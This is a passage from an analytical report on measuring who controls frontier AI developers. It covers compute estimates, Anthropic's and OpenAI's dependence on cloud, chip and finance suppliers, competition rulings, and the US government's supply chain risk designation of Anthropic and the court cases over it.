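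The same approach supports the estimate for Anthropic. An Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, had about 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and a site in Mississippi that Anthropic probably also uses had about 200,000. Anthropic also rents Nvidia chips and TPUs, so a total above a million H100-equivalents is plausible.

Estimating a whole fleet from a few sites is much riskier. Before Amazon published its Trainium2 figure, Epoch AI estimated the total at about 2.5 million chips, based partly on these two campuses. The real number was 1.4 million, and Epoch AI cut its estimate in March 2026. The two campuses held about a million chips, which is compatible with Amazon's figure. The error came from assumptions about how many more chips Amazon had elsewhere. The overestimate came to about 720,000 H100-equivalents, more than SpaceX's entire fleet at the time.

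Some checks are also less independent than they look. CoreWeave reported 850 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, from which the researchers estimated that it was running 781,000 H100-equivalents. To check this, they applied the ratio of chips to power at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, to the same 850 megawatts and got 734,000. Since both estimates rely on that figure, their agreement can't show that CoreWeave reported its capacity correctly. A check against revenue is more useful. At typical rental prices, the estimated fleet would have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, and CoreWeave earned $5.1 billion.

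Researchers can also use power to check the estimated world total of AI chips. Running every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts, including cooling and other equipment, according to Epoch AI. If the world's data centres had far less power than that, either the sales estimate would be wrong or many chips would be sitting in storage. But the data centres that researchers have mapped so far hold only a minority of the world's AI compute.

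Images don't show who is renting the chips inside a building. As *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out, customers can use many AI supercomputers remotely, so a site's location doesn't show who uses it either. Records that name the user can also mislead. Epoch AI's table of record-breaking data centres lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as its user in September 2024, but Anthropic's deal dates from May 2026. The column appears to show the present user beside an old date, so anyone building a history has to check when each user started.

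### Whether compute is a good measure of control

One reason to use compute as a measure is that a developer without a large and growing supply soon falls behind. The compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Chips are getting cheaper, but not fast enough for a developer to keep up on a fixed budget. According to Epoch AI, the performance that a dollar buys rose by about 49% a year between 2023 and 2025, while the total computing power of AI chips sold per quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At those rates, a developer with a fixed budget would see its share of new compute shrink by about 40% a year.

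However, matching what a frontier model could do last year keeps getting cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a given level of performance falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Better algorithms also let developers train smaller models that soon match older, larger ones. Chinese companies probably have around a tenth of the world's compute, yet the best Chinese open-weight model was only six to seven months behind on the cyber index described earlier. The developer with the most compute also doesn't always win the most customers. The investment firm Menlo Ventures ranked Anthropic first among businesses buying AI, ahead of OpenAI and Google, and Epoch AI agrees with that order, although both rivals probably had more compute in 2025.

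Whether smaller developers catch up depends partly on how one measures performance, as Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, show mathematically. They compare a developer whose spending on training stays constant with one whose spending keeps growing. Better chips and algorithms help both, so the effective compute of both grows exponentially, by a factor of *a* a year for the constant spender and a larger factor *b* for the other. If *P* is performance and both start with compute *C*, the gap after *t* years is:

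Gap = P(bᵗ × C) − P(aᵗ × C)

If performance has a ceiling, such as a test score of 100%, both developers approach it and the gap closes. If performance has no ceiling and grows smoothly enough, the gap closes only if *P* grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. That is extremely slow growth, so the richer developer stays ahead permanently on many measures without a ceiling.

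Two models can be close on one measure and far apart on another. Suppose one gets 99% of steps right and the other 99.9%. On a 100-step task where any mistake causes failure, the first succeeds 37% of the time and the second 90%. Fogelson and colleagues expect abilities to spread widely in some fields and stay concentrated in others. They think policymakers should work out which measure matters in a given field before choosing a response.

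Compute is therefore a reasonable measure of who can train the most capable models now, but a poor measure of who will have a particular ability in two years. If an ability is dangerous as soon as it exists, even a six-month lead matters, because during that time only the developer with the most compute can decide whether to release it. Once cheaper models have the same ability, that developer can still withhold its own model but can't prevent others from getting the ability elsewhere.

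## Measuring dependence on cloud, chip and finance suppliers

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, so they can train and sell models only while other companies keep supplying them. Supplier dependence is how far a developer would have to slow down or stop if one supplier of compute, chips or finance withdrew. Anthropic's dependence is the easiest to measure because the company had to describe its main contracts when it listed. According to KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, it warned investors that its business could suffer if suppliers reduced, repriced or ended its compute.

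### How suppliers gain influence without votes

The most obvious measure of dependence on a supplier is exclusivity. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider until January 2025. It then had a right of first refusal, which let it offer new capacity before OpenAI could buy elsewhere. It gave up that right in OpenAI's October 2025 reorganisation.

When chips are scarce, a supplier can also decide whose order to fill first. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs". These companies can also see how much compute Anthropic needs, which is useful to a competitor.

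A supplier's right to end a contract can matter even if the supplier never uses it, because a developer that could lose its chips in three months has a reason not to offend the supplier. A supplier that finances a developer through milestone payments may similarly get several chances to withhold money. If each payment depends on how much of the supplier's equipment the developer has installed, the developer also has a reason to choose that equipment over a rival's.

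Secured debt gives a lender a claim on particular assets, such as chips, if the borrower stops paying. The lender usually has little power before a default and a great deal after one.

Some suppliers also resell the developer's models. A business that uses Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's cloud already has an account with Amazon, so Amazon could steer that business towards another model.

### From contracts to a profile

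A measurer needs four facts about each contract:

- **Share of compute:** how much of the developer's total comes from this supplier. Spending is a rough substitute, since a dollar buys more computing power from some suppliers than from others.
- **Remaining term:** how long the supplier has promised to deliver.
- **Exit terms:** who can end the contract early, for what reasons and with how much notice.
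- **Time to switch:** how long it would take to get the same capacity elsewhere and adapt the software to it.

A measure of dependence should record exit terms separately for the developer and the supplier. A developer that can't end the contract has to keep paying, but its compute is at risk only if the supplier can end the contract. In headlines, "non-cancelable" usually means that the developer can't cancel.

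The four facts make it possible to estimate what a withdrawal would cost:

Uncovered months = months needed to switch − months of notice

Compute at risk = supplier's share of compute × uncovered months

No compute is at risk if the notice period is longer than the time the developer needs to switch suppliers, or if the contract would have ended anyway. Otherwise, the loss is measured in months of the developer's entire compute supply, so losing half of it for six months counts as three months.

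### Anthropic's profile

Anthropic has committed to pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon at least $110.0 billion and Microsoft at least $44.9 billion, even if Anthropic doesn't use the cloud capacity. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, spreads each sum evenly over the length of its contract and gets about $16.5 billion, $11.0 billion and $6.7 billion a year, respectively.

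Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX have grown quickly. At $1.25 billion a month, the original lease would have cost roughly $45 billion by May 2029, the end date Forkast gives. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that by October Anthropic had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion, and that the monthly bill was due to reach about $3.1 billion once SpaceX had delivered everything, which Anthropic expected in December 2026.

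Broadcom is the other large supplier. KSL puts Anthropic's Broadcom-related equipment leases at about $161.2 billion. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) gives their length as five years, so they would cost about $32 billion a year.

The table shows each supplier's percentage of these yearly amounts, which total about $104 billion. The last column comes from Cape Fear Advisors, which compared Anthropic's yearly commitment with each supplier's revenue.

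| Supplier | Share of planned spending | Contract ends | Early exit | Anthropic's commitment as a share of supplier's revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SpaceX | 36% | 2029 | Either side, on 90 days' notice, from early 2027 | 63% |
| Broadcom | 31% | Five-year leases | Either side, but only after a default | 39% |
| Google | 16% | July 2033 | Anthropic, if Google commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it | 4.1% |
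| Amazon | 11% | April 2036 | Anthropic, on the same condition | 1.5% |
| Microsoft | 6% | Mid-2033 | Anthropic, on the same condition or for capacity Microsoft hasn't delivered | 2.1% |

These shares are rough because they leave out smaller suppliers, use minimum payments for the three cloud companies, and count all the Broadcom equipment as already in place. But many of Anthropic's leases don't start until 2027 or 2028, so SpaceX's share in early 2027 is probably higher than 36%.

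SpaceX is the weak point in the profile. Anthropic generally buys compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, but SpaceX could leave with three months' notice:

36% × (9 to 15 months) = about 3 to 5 months of Anthropic's whole compute supply

The supplier that could end these agreements owns a competing developer. But Anthropic can leave on the same terms, so it is obliged to spend far less than $120.5 billion. The initial periods end in January and March 2027. If Anthropic gave notice on both agreements as early as it could, the later one would end around June, and seven months at the full rate would cost about $22 billion.

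Several things could shorten the time Anthropic needs to switch suppliers. It runs its models on four families of chips, from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and uses software to assign work among them. It has also started leasing data centres before choosing their chips. Global Data Center Hub points out that such a building can take whatever chips are available when it is finished. But replacing a third of Anthropic's compute during a chip shortage might still take longer than an ordinary order.

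Two suppliers can also rely on the same chip design without the list of contracts showing it. Broadcom supplies Google's TPUs, so a problem with the TPU design could affect the rows for both companies. If all the equipment leased through Broadcom consists of TPUs, Google's chip designs or cloud account for up to 47% of the planned spending. The measurer should therefore add the chip's designer to each row.

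### Financing with conditions

Google agreed in March 2026 to provide up to $20 billion in further financing, which Anthropic could request until the end of 2030. The money depended on Anthropic's revenue over the previous 12 months and on conditions in some of its compute agreements with other companies. Google could defer the money tied to a revenue target if Anthropic missed it, though Anthropic had always met these targets.

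Amazon's offer of up to $15 billion comes in steps of $5 billion, each tied to a compute capacity milestone. Cape Fear Advisors describe these as delivery milestones that Amazon has to meet, and say the offer expires 30 months after Anthropic's listing. If they are right about the milestones, a late delivery by Amazon would delay both the chips and the money.

Amazon's older notes, which are interest-free, also let it collect without waiting for Anthropic to pay. If Anthropic still owes money on them when they fall due, Amazon can choose to deduct the debt from what it owes Anthropic under their commercial agreements instead of taking cash.

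Broadcom offered the largest sum, $42 billion, but Anthropic gets no cash. It can only issue notes to Broadcom to cover the rent on Broadcom's equipment. Rijo found that the notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during a "Breach Period" under the contract. Broadcom adds the interest to the debt every quarter. After three years, $1 billion of rent covered this way would become a debt of $1.31 billion at the lower rate, or $1.47 billion at the higher one.

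The notes would keep the chips running if Anthropic were short of money, but they would also increase its debt to Broadcom, a supplier it already couldn't leave. Anyone measuring this dependence should track how much of the $42 billion Anthropic has drawn, because the offer alone gives Broadcom much less power than a large unpaid balance would.

AMD's financing is tied most directly to its own products. It promised to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock as delivery and deployment of its chips reached certain milestones. The supply agreement covers 2 gigawatts of capacity, according to Forkast.

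Seven suppliers bought $26 billion of non-voting shares at Anthropic's listing: Google, AMD, Microsoft, Nvidia, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC's investment arm. The purchases probably reduced Google's and AMD's influence. Google paid about $10 billion and AMD $2.5 billion, and Zinner explains that both sums counted against financing they had already promised. Anthropic got $12.5 billion at once without having to satisfy the original conditions.

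The remaining conditional investment is up to $10 billion from Google, $15 billion from Amazon and $2.5 billion from AMD. Anthropic had $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of September and expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sales. The $27.5 billion of conditional money is 11% of their total, so threatening to withhold it would now give the three companies little influence over Anthropic. Compute is harder to replace than finance, at least while investors remain keen on Anthropic.

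### When a supplier's money comes back

In circular financing, a supplier invests in or lends to a developer, which spends the money on the supplier's products. The supplier reports more revenue and may also report a gain on its investment. Broadcom's notes are an unusually pure case because the loan and the rent would cancel out without cash changing hands.

Sales like these may make demand look stronger than it is, and a fall in the developer's value could reduce its suppliers' revenue and the value of their investments at the same time. Whether the developer could pay its bills without the suppliers' money matters more for measuring control.

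Anthropic's dependence on outside funding to pay for compute has fallen quickly. In the first half of 2025, it spent about twice its revenue on compute and infrastructure, so at least half of that spending had to come from investors or lenders. In the third quarter of 2026, it had revenue of $17.0 billion and compute costs of $9.9 billion. Some of that revenue came from suppliers that also buy its models, but money circulating between Anthropic and its suppliers now funds much less of the business than it did.

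The loop also includes little-known companies, one of which was created to borrow about $35 billion, buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom guaranteed $29 billion of that debt, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* traces almost $50 billion of debt for Anthropic's chips and data centres, much of it from early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply. Lenders agreed partly because Broadcom would support much of the chip debt if Anthropic stopped paying. A newer or weaker developer might not find a guarantor, so a few chip companies could help decide who gets to compete by choosing whose debts to guarantee.

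### Why Anthropic's commitments have so many totals

Published totals for Anthropic's commitments run from $276 billion to more than $900 billion. Most of the differences come from what each total includes.

| Total | What it counts |
| --- | --- |
| $276.2 billion | Minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft |
| $417 billion | Compute and infrastructure contracts, probably those signed after 2025 |
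| $518 billion | Six partners in a September draft of the prospectus |
| $542 billion to $567 billion | The $417 billion plus an estimate for TPU capacity in 2028 to 2031 |
| Up to $750 billion | Cloud purchases plus chip leases |
| About $800 billion | Probably all commitments in the October filing, allowing for overlaps |
| $900.9 billion | All purchase and lease obligations in the November filing, running to 2045 |

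Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) call the $417 billion "future compute and infrastructure leases" in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*. Forlini describes it more broadly as compute deals with various providers, and dates them to 31 December 2025. The $417 billion can't be the total on that date, because Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases that had not yet started then came to only about $105 billion. It most likely covers contracts signed later.

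The filing listed $265.6 billion of purchase commitments and $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started at the end of June, plus about $245 billion of later agreements. These add up to about $832 billion, but the categories overlap, so Mowshowitz's October estimate of roughly $800 billion is reasonable.

The most complete figure for Anthropic's compute commitments is $900.9 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion is due within 12 months of the end of September and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. The total probably leaves out the TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031, which could cost another $125 billion to $150 billion. Anthropic omitted that capacity from the version of the table published a week earlier, which totaled $895.4 billion.

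Some totals of Anthropic's spending commitments add minimum amounts to maximum ones. The $518 billion combines minimum payments to the three cloud companies, the Broadcom leases, $20 billion for AMD and up to $84.5 billion for xAI, most of which Anthropic could cancel. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) reports that Anthropic had pledged at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Google's parent, SpaceXAI and Microsoft. The amounts reach that total only if they include the full $120.5 billion for SpaceXAI, so almost a third of the stated minimum is a maximum.

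These totals don't measure dependence, because a bigger commitment can mean a more secure supply of chips or a greater risk of default, depending on whether revenue keeps up. Most of Anthropic's customers can leave or cut their usage at short notice, so its revenue is much less certain than its bills.

### OpenAI's suppliers

OpenAI has signed about $730 billion of compute contracts, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). About $300 billion is with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. Amazon has $248 billion from OpenAI and Anthropic combined, and Anthropic's share is $110 billion, which leaves about $138 billion from OpenAI. The remaining $42 billion or so is with smaller suppliers.

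Oracle and Microsoft account for three-quarters of OpenAI's contracted spending. Anthropic's planned spending is less concentrated, with about two-thirds going to its two largest suppliers, but the comparison is loose because the OpenAI figure covers whole contracts and the Anthropic figure covers a typical year. The Oracle contract includes a lot of capacity that doesn't exist yet, so Microsoft's share of the compute OpenAI uses today is probably higher than its 34% share of the contracts.

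The rest of OpenAI's profile is mostly blank. AIStockWire could mark $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable, but most of OpenAI's contracts have no public cancellation terms. The profile should leave unknown terms blank, since it would be wrong to assume either that Oracle could withdraw immediately or that it is bound for years.

Microsoft also has rights to use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, so it could keep selling them even if the two companies fell out. In April 2026 they agreed to make that licence non-exclusive, and OpenAI became free to sell its products through other clouds. OpenAI depends on Microsoft much less than it did two years ago, at least in terms of exclusivity.

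Chip companies have tied money to deployment at OpenAI too. In September 2025, Nvidia announced a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Early in 2026, Nvidia instead bought about $30 billion of shares in a funding round. Counting the letter as a contract would have greatly exaggerated Nvidia's leverage.

AMD bought a stake in Anthropic as part of their deal, but it offered OpenAI, another customer, a stake in AMD. OpenAI can receive up to 160 million AMD shares, around a tenth of the company, as it deploys AMD chips and AMD's share price passes certain targets. This difference suggests that AMD needed OpenAI's order badly.

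### How competition authorities judged these ties

In January 2025, staff of the Federal Trade Commission, an American competition authority, published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They used the agency's power to demand information the companies had kept private. They found that the cloud companies had gained shares in the developers or a part of their revenue, along with various rights to consultation, some control or exclusivity. The developers had promised to spend much of the investment on their investors' clouds.

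The staff were concerned that the partnerships could make it harder for other companies to get chips and engineers, and harder for the developers to switch clouds. They also thought the cloud companies could learn technical and commercial secrets unavailable to their rivals. They didn't decide whether any partnership was illegal. American merger law doesn't require proof of control, because the Clayton Act can forbid the purchase of even a minority stake if it may substantially lessen competition.

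British law is more useful for measuring control because it recognises three levels of influence. A company has material influence, the lowest level, when it can significantly affect another company's policy. It has de facto control when it decides that policy in practice. A controlling interest usually means more than half of the votes. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a merger when a company reaches one of these levels or moves to a higher one.

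In March 2025, after an inquiry of about 15 months, the CMA decided that it couldn't review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. The inquiry had begun partly because of Microsoft's role in Sam Altman's return to OpenAI in 2023. The CMA found that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019 but had not since gained de facto control. By the time of the decision, OpenAI had become less reliant on Microsoft for compute, which counted against a finding of control.

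The CMA found that Microsoft had special influence, although some readers took its decision to mean the opposite. The CMA also warned against reading the decision as a sign that there were no competition concerns.

In November 2024, the CMA found that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic. Google had no votes or board seat. The decision came before Google's 2026 financing and most of the current compute contracts, so it doesn't show whether Google has material influence today.

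Under the CMA's merger guidance, a lender may have material influence through finance alone if the borrower depends on it so heavily that the lender could threaten to withdraw the money unless the borrower changed its policy. This would be hard to show for Google or Amazon at the moment because Anthropic has large cash reserves. It might have been easier in early 2025, when compute cost Anthropic twice what it earned.

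The US Justice Department came closer to forcing a change in November 2024, when, after winning its case over Google's dominance in search, it proposed making Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. It dropped the idea in March 2025, saying a forced sale could have unintended consequences, and asked for advance notice of future investments instead. Since then, authorities have paid more attention to cloud computing in general. A CMA panel recommended in July 2025 that the authority investigate whether Amazon and Microsoft need special rules, and the European Commission opened inquiries into both companies' cloud businesses that November.

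### Customers have power too

SpaceX can end its contracts with Anthropic at short notice, but Anthropic's yearly commitment equals 63% of SpaceX's revenue. Few companies would give that up to put pressure on a competitor unless another customer was ready to take the chips. Anthropic's commitment to Nscale, a small cloud company, is about 23 times Nscale's revenue, so Nscale is far more dependent on Anthropic than the reverse.

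Oracle is in a similar position with OpenAI. The press reported in 2025 that their $300 billion contract would run for about five years. That would be about $60 billion a year, more than Oracle's revenue in its 2025 financial year. A supplier that borrows to build data centres for one customer can't easily stop supplying that customer.

The argument is much weaker for Google, Amazon and Microsoft, where Anthropic's commitment equals 1.5% to 4.1% of revenue. Any of them could lose Anthropic's payments and remain highly profitable. But Amazon valued its Anthropic notes and shares at $238.7 billion at the end of September, more than twice the minimum Anthropic has promised to spend with it over ten years. If Amazon withheld compute from Anthropic, it could lose far more on its investment than it gained for its own models.

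However, a developer's size doesn't protect it in every kind of dispute. A supplier that would never cancel a contract might still deliver late, charge more for extra capacity or give its own lab the newest chips. The supplier loses less by applying pressure in these ways than by cancelling, and outsiders would find it much harder to detect.

### What would show actual influence

The clearest evidence of dependence would be that a developer changed a decision because a supplier wanted it to. Board minutes or emails could show this, and lawsuits sometimes make such documents public. An executive's statement that a supplier had "no influence" would be much weaker evidence, as would a competitor's claim that it had a lot.

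Without documents, researchers can look at timing. Suppose Anthropic missed one of Google's revenue targets, Google provided the money anyway, and Anthropic then moved a large amount of work to TPUs. That would suggest Google provided the money in exchange for the move, especially if TPUs were a poor choice for the work. It wouldn't prove it, because a cut in TPU prices could also have led Anthropic to move.

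Delivery records would help show who gets compute first. Sean reports that Microsoft told investors in October that some of the chip capacity it rents from other companies was arriving late. If Microsoft's customers had to wait while its own AI products got all the compute they needed, that would be evidence of favouritism rather than just a shortage that delayed everyone.

Evidence of independence is easier to find than evidence of dependence. OpenAI signed contracts worth about $438 billion with Oracle and Amazon while Microsoft was one of its largest shareholders. Anthropic committed more money to Google than to Amazon, even though Amazon is its largest outside investor and makes a competing chip. Both developers seem to have been free to buy from a big shareholder's rivals, so there are clear limits to how much those shareholders influence the choice of supplier. The contracts are weaker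 evidence of whether a supplier could delay a model or change how a developer releases it, for which there is no comparable public test.

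## Recording the powers governments hold over developers

A government can refuse to buy a developer's model, forbid others to buy it, withhold an export licence, or order the developer to prioritize military work. A shareholder table shows none of these powers, and even when a state owns shares, its percentage can be a misleading measure of its control. The Chinese state got a board seat at a ByteDance subsidiary with only 1% of the shares. The United States took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025 but promised to vote with Intel's board on most matters.

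### One line for each power

| Power | Who can use it | How fast | Who can review it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State shares and board seats | The fund or agency that holds them | At the next board or shareholder meeting | Courts, under company law |
| Procurement and blacklisting (US) | The Secretary of War and other agency heads | Days | Federal courts |
| Export controls and licences (US) | The Commerce Department | At once, by letter to a single company | Federal courts, on narrow grounds |
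| Emergency orders (US) | The President and officials acting for the President | Days | Federal courts, usually afterwards |
| Restricting a model's sale (EU) | The European Commission | Probably months | EU courts |

Each line should name an official or agency rather than "the United States", which also includes the judges who may overrule that official. It should also show whether the power can make a developer act or only stop it from acting. Blacklists, licences and sales restrictions mostly prevent or punish actions, but an emergency order can require a developer to act. For example, the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President require companies to accept defence contracts and fill them before other orders.

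Export controls need an entry for every company they affect, not just the company the government notifies. In April 2025 the Commerce Department told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, but the developers who lost access to the chips were Chinese. That summer the government agreed to grant licences, and Nvidia and AMD agreed to hand over 15% of the revenue from the sales, so the power to refuse a licence evidently includes the power to charge for one.

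### State shares in China and the United States

China's special management shares, often called golden shares, usually amount to about 1% of a company but come with more influence than a 1% stake normally gives. In 2021 a company owned by three state bodies bought 1% of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary and appointed one of the subsidiary's three directors. If the board decides by majority, each director has a third of the power on the Banzhaf index, so the state's formal influence on the board is about 33 times its economic stake.

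In 2023 a fund linked to China's internet regulator took 1% of an Alibaba media subsidiary in Guangzhou. That stake and the state's 1% stake in a ByteDance subsidiary are in units that run media and content businesses, not in the parent companies. Neither is evidence that a state director has a vote on ByteDance's Doubao models or Alibaba's Qwen models, so a measurer should record each stake under the subsidiary's name and not write "ByteDance, 1%".

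State-linked companies also buy larger, ordinary stakes. China Mobile, a state-controlled telephone company, has held roughly 10% of the AI company iFlytek, which makes it the largest shareholder. Huafa, a group owned by the city of Zhuhai, put 500 million yuan into Z.ai in 2025. Press reports valued Z.ai at 20 billion yuan or more, so Huafa probably bought no more than 2.5%. (Gulf and Singaporean sovereign funds hold stakes in American developers on similar terms, as ordinary investors.)

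The shares may add little to the Chinese state's existing powers. Developers have to pass a security assessment and register most public chatbots before launch, so the regulator can block a launch without owning any part of the developer.

The American government's stake in Intel is almost the reverse of a golden share. In August 2025 the government converted grants and other funding worth $8.9 billion into 433 million shares, but took no board seat. The stake has little direct bearing on frontier developers today, because TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the chips they use. It would matter more if Intel's factories became a serious alternative to TSMC, since the government would then own part of a supplier that several developers needed.

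### The designation of Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

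On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The court later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, because one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

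Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred the military's contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. An under secretary wrote a four-page justification on 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal designation the next day.

The Secretary relied on two laws. Section 3252 of Title 10, which dates from 2010, lets him exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems if an adversary might sabotage or subvert them. He must first consult officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress. The other law, section 4713 of Title 41, comes from a 2018 act on supply chain security. A company has 60 days to challenge an exclusion under that act and must do so in the federal appeals court in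 Washington (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*), so Anthropic had to litigate in two courts at once.

Agencies including the Treasury and the State Department began cutting off Claude within days. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it, and one partner switched to a rival's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it 50% to 100% of its defence-related revenue and several billion dollars of its total 2026 revenue. The government didn't rebut that estimate, but nobody could test it because a court suspended the measures within a month.

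Anthropic's agreement with the department was worth at most $200 million over two years. Most of the loss it feared would therefore have come from other customers, so the department's power over Anthropic came largely from its power over the companies that deal with Anthropic. Anthropic later warned investors that government attitudes could hurt its relations with customers, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026).

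The government also needed Anthropic. It gave its agencies up to six months to stop using Claude. The day after the designation, the same under secretary emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to say they were "very close" to a deal. The National Security Agency had begun using Anthropic's new Mythos model by April, according to news reports that the court cites.

### Two courts, two answers

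| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Court | Federal district court in northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| Request to suspend | Granted on 26 March | Refused on 8 April |
| Main ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful, by 2 to 1, 25 September |
| Further steps | Government's appeal against the March order on hold | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October |

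In the August ruling, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the designation violated section 3252, and that the section gave Hegseth no authority to ban contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. The evidence on the technology all favored Anthropic, which showed that it can't access, alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

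Anthropic won only in part, because Lin rejected its claim that the President had exceeded his authority, and her ruling leaves the department free to buy its AI elsewhere. AP's *Judge* (2026) reported that the government was expected to fight the decision. The government had already appealed her March order, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the Washington court ruled.

The majority of the Washington judges read the 2018 act much more broadly, holding that a company can be a supply chain risk because of "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", according to an analysis by CCIA, a technology trade association (*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it from performing national security work (Huamani, *Federal court says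 US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

The September decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work. The California ruling was still in effect then, so the wider measures, including the government-wide ban, remained blocked. Anthropic's request for a rehearing was still pending in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive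 since 2018. Three reversals are weak evidence for that forecast without a count of the similar requests the court turned down.

The case needs two lines in the record, one for each law. Hegseth acted under both laws within three days of his threat. A court suspended the section 3252 measures after 27 days and struck them down after six months, but no court has suspended the section 4713 measures. An entry that read only "federal courts can review" would hide that difference.

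### The EU's power over sales

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model and ask the provider to reduce the model's risks, restrict its sale, or withdraw it from the European market. These are formally requests, but a provider that doesn't comply faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to breaches of the act's other rules for these models.

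The maximum fine depends on a company's revenue in the previous financial year, which favours companies that are growing quickly. At the rate of its third quarter of 2026, Anthropic would have annual revenue of $68 billion, and the maximum fine based on that revenue would be about $2 billion. But a fine imposed in 2026 would be limited by its 2025 revenue, which was far lower.

The EU procedure is slower than the American one and gives providers more protection. The Commission has to give a provider its preliminary findings and a chance to respond before fining it, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission's power is also narrower in that it covers only the European market. The Commission can't order a developer to train or release a model, or stop it selling one in America. But a developer that didn't want to maintain a separate European version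 might change the model everywhere.

### Scoring a power that nobody has used

Until February 2026, a scoring system based on past use would have rated the supply chain laws close to zero. Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* describes the 2018 act as rarely used, and Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, calls the designation under section 3252 unprecedented. Scoring every power as if governments were about to use it is no better, since they leave many drastic powers unused for decades.

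A standard statistical compromise is Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of an event that may never have happened:

Chance of use in the next year = (years with a use + 1) ÷ (years observed + 2)

Section 3252 had existed for about 15 years without anyone using it against an AI developer, so the rule gives a 1 ÷ 17 chance of use, or about 6% a year. But for most of those years there were no frontier developers to use it on. The rule also gives a new power, such as the Commission's in August 2026, a 50% chance of use in its first year, because there is no record yet.

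Recording a power's status is more informative than recording a probability. The status shows whether the power exists only in law, an official has threatened a developer with it, an official has used it, or a court has upheld it or struck it down. The Defense Production Act would have the status "threatened" for Anthropic, with a note that no court has decided whether it can force a developer to drop restrictions on a model's use. The Commission's power to restrict sales would have the status "in law".

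A power may also work without being used, if developers accept a government's terms because they fear being blacklisted. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic, in its request for a rehearing, argues that the September ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. That is a litigant's argument, but a measurer can look for evidence of it by comparing developers' contract terms and usage policies before and after a threat. A change soon after the threat would justify moving the power up from "in law", even if no official signed an order.

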